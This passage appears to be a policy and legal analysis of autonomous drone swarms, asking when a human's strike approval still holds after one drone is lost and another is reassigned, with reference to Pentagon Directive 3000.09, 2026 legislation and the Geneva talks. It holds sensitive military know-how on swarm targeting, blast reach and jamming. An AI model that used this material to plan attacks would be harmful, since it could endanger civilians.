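Several things the human considered when approving A for target 2 may differ for C. If C's explosive charge is four times as heavy, a given blast pressure reaches about 1.6 times as far and covers an area about 2.5 times as large. C may have to approach over houses instead of fields. If C arrives eight minutes later than A would have, a person on foot could walk more than 600 metres in that time, far enough to enter the danger area from well outside it.

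The approval for B's attack may also depend on A. If A's job was to watch the street for civilians during B's attack, B should wait for a new decision even though its target hasn't changed. The operator would have to record this dependence when approving the plan, because the planner's table of values doesn't include it.

The main drawback is the number of requests. If a swarm of 50 drones loses ten, and each loss leads to one request that takes 30 seconds to consider, the operator needs five minutes to answer them all.

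### Approving a list of targets

If the human approved a list of targets, any of the drones may attack any target on it, so C can move to target 2 immediately. The human's judgement that target 2 is military still applies whichever drone attacks, but the expected harm to people nearby depends on the drone. The list should therefore set limits for each target, such as the heaviest warhead, the number of drones, the permitted directions of approach and the latest time of attack. If C can't meet the limits for target 2, the approval should not cover an attack by C.

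C also has to find the right target. If target 2 is a moving truck and A was the only drone tracking it, there may be two similar trucks when C arrives. The approval should lapse unless C can reliably identify the one the human approved.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a similar problem. A brigade sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if an attack broke the law.

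At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. If other tanks are in the area, a drone can't easily distinguish them from those in the formation. Approving a list therefore works better for fixed targets, such as three buildings, than for moving ones.

### Approving an effect

A commander might instead order the swarm to stop three rocket launchers from firing before noon. The Pentagon's planned software for commanding mixed groups of vehicles would let operators state the effects they want in this way. If the swarm then lost A, the planner might calculate that B and C can no longer destroy all three launchers but can destroy the truck that carries their ammunition.

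That could be clever, but the human has never seen the truck or checked who is near it. Approving an effect can therefore let software select new targets. To prevent this, the approval could apply only to means the human has already considered, and lapse if the swarm can't achieve the effect with them.

An approval should also lapse once the swarm has achieved the intended effect or can no longer achieve it. For example, if the aim is to stop an enemy column by destroying three bridges, and the two remaining drones can destroy only two, the column can use the third. Drone B's attack on the first bridge may now be pointless, even though neither B nor its target has changed. Someone should then reconsider the whole attack. A planner that adds up a separate value for each bridge would instead continue with the two most valuable ones.

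### Approving a type of target in an area

The broadest approval might cover any rocket launcher in a certain valley until 2 p.m. The loss of A doesn't affect this approval, so B and C may still attack any launchers they find there, including a fourth one that nobody knew about when the human gave the approval.

The human approved a description of targets and an area, so the targets, their number and the people near each of them can all change without a new decision. The approval should apply only within the boundary and until the deadline, and it should lapse earlier if the reason for choosing the valley no longer holds, for example because refugees have started to cross it. A maximum number of attacks would also help, because a commander who expects three launchers may not want fifty drones to attack everything that looks like a launcher.

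### When the law requires an attack to stop

As the Lieber Institute commentary on swarms in Ukraine points out, a commander who uses a swarm has the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as one who orders an artillery strike. An earlier approval doesn't replace these duties.

Distinction means attacking only military targets. A correct list satisfies this when the human approves it, but C would still violate the principle if it attacked a civilian truck by mistake. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If A is lost, C's heavier warhead may increase the harm, and in the bridge example the loss also makes the advantage much smaller.

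The duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack depends on the target and the expected harm, so the loss of a drone does not trigger it by itself. If C carries the same warhead as A and arrives at the same time from the same direction, there is little legal reason to ask the human again. But B may have to break off its attack if a bus stops beside target 1, even though the human approved exactly that pairing.

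Jamming makes it unclear who has to notice the bus. C's camera may capture it, but the commander can't see the picture, and the software may be unable to recognise a bus or have no instruction to stop for one. A commander who expects jamming can foresee this before launch, so there is a strong argument that feasible precautions include either a check the drone can make by itself or a limit that keeps it away from places where it would need one.

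### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the targets. The categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may prioritise these targets and determine when to fire. Moving C to target 2 and dropping target 3 both fit this definition, because the operator selected all three targets. The directive doesn't require a human to approve which drone attacks which target.

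A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a type of target, such as one model of tank. A swarm that may attack any launcher in a valley is therefore an autonomous weapon, meaning it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If the human approves only an effect, the swarm's category depends on whether an operator also selected the targets.

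The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

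Under one rule that bears directly on losses, a system must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. For example, if the commander allowed only small warheads near the clinic and drone C carried a large one, C would have to stop or ask. But if nobody entered that limit, the software couldn't check C's warhead against it.

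Until 2023, Pentagon policy also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets after losing their link. The current text omits this rule, but the change may make little difference, because a weapon designed to select its own targets when the link fails would not count as semi-autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

These rules come from the directive's January 2023 edition, and a newer one could differ. The White House issued a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI on 5 June 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. Just Security recommends using the update to clarify how tightly an operator must define a target group, which would help in the case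 of the scattered tanks.

Congress may also add requirements. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Those records might show why someone chose target 2 but not why C replaced A. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the armed forces included harmful reassignments, it could show how common they are.

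### The UN talks of November 2026

International law is unlikely to provide a more specific rule soon. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead work on a text in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it should be binding.

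The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

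Even a binding treaty might not cover the three-drone case. JURIST cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A swarm that only redistributes its drones among targets a human has selected could fall outside that definition, even if the reassignment greatly changes the danger to civilians. The experts could address this by also covering the choice of weapon, but that would bring many existing air defence systems into the negotiations.

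### Where human control should sit

Three legal articles from 2026 suggest different ways to keep humans in control. They agree that a human at a button is not enough.

The Lieber Institute commentary on Ukraine focuses on how a swarm's design combines the actions of its drones. In some small groups, each drone attacks only if its own conditions for engaging are met, which makes each human confirmation easy to trace. In large operations, the attack succeeds if enough drones get through, so the designers expect losses. In other groups, one drone leads and the rest follow, so they all repeat its mistakes.

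Losing a drone affects these designs differently. If A is one of three drones with separate confirmations, an investigator can still see who confirmed B's attack. If A is the leader, another drone may have to take over with different information, and the human who set A's limits may not have considered how A's successor would behave. The commentary recommends that, before the system flies, legal reviewers be able to say where humans exercise judgement in each mode of operation. The review should include the mode that begins when a drone is lost.

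The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) argues that approving each attack can't be the main safeguard, because jamming cuts links and operators have too little time and attention. It proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into mapped cells, each with a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. A drone could attack a defined class of target by itself in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, but would need a higher safety rating or direct human control in a cell with a hospital. The drone would carry the map on board, so it could change its behaviour at a boundary without receiving a message.

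This would help in the three-drone example if C had to cross into a more restricted cell to reach target 2, but C's position has to be known accurately enough. If satellite navigation fails and the error in C's position grows by 10 metres a minute, it could reach 200 metres after 20 minutes. The article accepts that a drone shouldn't operate autonomously in a cell where its position is too uncertain.

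The map can also become outdated, which is a larger problem. If civilians move into an "empty" cell during jamming, the drone will still treat it as empty until the approval expires. The article acknowledges that keeping the map right is "the real work". It goes too far in claiming that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. Asking a human while the link works can prevent mistakes, as long as nobody assumes the same protection exists when the link fails. The article itself notes that drones connected by optical fibre have a link the enemy can't jam.

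In *The End of the Loop*, a law journal article from Georgetown University, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop using "the loop" to assess AI and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. One problem is that a human can be in the loop for choosing a target but out of it for replacing the drone assigned to that target. The term also doesn't distinguish someone who understands a decision from someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on.

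DiNapoli wants to look at the whole system of people and machines, including how engineers designed and tested it. One example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Steering control had accidentally shifted from one station to another, which confused the crew. The Navy blamed the sailors, but safety investigators found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made their errors more likely. Something similar could happen after a reassignment. An operator who thinks C is still on its way to target 3 might send friendly soldiers towards target 2.

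The argument against the "human in the loop" concept is convincing, but according to Just Security, "meaningful human control" is as ambiguous as the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Either standard would need a specific rule for drone losses, such as requiring a new human decision whenever the replacement drone carries a larger warhead.

### Checking each new pairing automatically

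Software could help apply such rules. The Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement (APWE) is a decision aid that takes the operator through the steps before a strike, such as confirming the target's identity and estimating the harm to people and property nearby. It checks the strike against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and blocks the weapon until every step is complete, but a human still makes the decision.

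Four nations tested the aid as part of a shared command system in a large exercise, in which one operator controlled unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, at sea and under water. Military participants rated the aid among the system's three greatest strengths, and their feedback suggested it reduced stress. These opinions are encouraging, but they don't measure how many wrong strikes the aid would stop.

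After a loss, the aid would be most useful if it repeated the steps that depend on which drone attacks. When C takes over target 2, for example, the software should discard the harm estimate for A's warhead and calculate a new one for C's, but it may be able to keep the confirmation that the target is military. If it carried over all of A's completed steps, the operator would see every step ticked even though nobody had assessed C's attack.

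### Four designs when communications fail

A designer can make the swarm request approval again after a loss, let it reassign drones within the approved list, make approvals expire, or make the drones stand down when they lose the link to the operator. The table shows the score in the three-drone example if A is lost and jamming then cuts that link, but B and C can still communicate with each other.

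| Design | What B and C do | Score | Main cost under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | B continues, and C keeps target 3 or waits for an answer | 12 if C continues, 9 if it waits | C can't switch even if the switch would be harmless |
| Reassign within the list | C moves to target 2 | 13 | Nobody checks the new pairing |
| Let approvals expire | C moves to target 2 if it can arrive in time | 13, or 9 if C switches but arrives too late | The swarm abandons valid targets, or attacks on old information before the deadline |
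| Stand down | Both break off | 0 | The enemy can stop the attack by jamming it |

These scores don't include civilian harm, which is the main reason to choose a more cautious design. They show that asking for approval again can have very little effect on the mission if each drone continues with its approved target while it waits. In other cases the delay could do much more harm, for example if target 2 were a launcher about to fire at a city.

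An expiry time works without a link because each drone can carry a clock. But before the planner reassigns a drone, it has to check that the drone can reach the new target before the approval expires. If the approval for target 2 expires at 12:10 and C can't get there until 12:14, C should stay on target 3. Otherwise, it gives up an attack it could have made and reaches target 2 when it is no longer allowed to attack. A short expiry time reduces the risk that people have moved into the area since the approval, but it rules out distant targets.

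Standing down when the link is lost gives the strongest protection against an unsupervised attack, but it also gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, and the drones still have to take their explosives somewhere safe. The designer must also choose carefully how long a silence counts as a lost link. Swarmer's operators can transmit only once a minute, so a drone that stood down after ten seconds of silence would never complete a mission. A drone that waited for two missed transmissions would continue for two minutes without contact.

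Jamming is more dangerous if it also stops the drones from communicating with one another. They then can't distinguish a drone that has crashed from one that has only lost its radio. Suppose all three drones are still flying, but each treats silence as a loss and selects the best target for a single drone. All three would attack target 1, which scores 10 points for A, 9 for B and 6 for C, and each would be acting within the approved list. A limit of one drone per target wouldn't prevent this, because each drone would receive no information about what the others were doing.

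A safer rule is to keep the last agreed pairing unless the drones can confirm a loss. If A has crashed, B and C score 12 instead of 13, but if A is only silent, the three drones still carry out the 20-point plan.

The operator could also approve replacement pairings before launch. Three drones and three targets have only nine pairings, so the operator would have time to compare warheads and routes before deciding whether drone C may attack target 2. Ten drones and ten targets have 100 pairings, which would take about 17 minutes to review at ten seconds each. If the drones came in only two types and started from the same place, the operator could review 20 combinations in just over three minutes. The operator can't know before launch who will be near the target when the drone arrives, so each approval would still need an expiry time and, if possible, a final check by the drone's own sensors.
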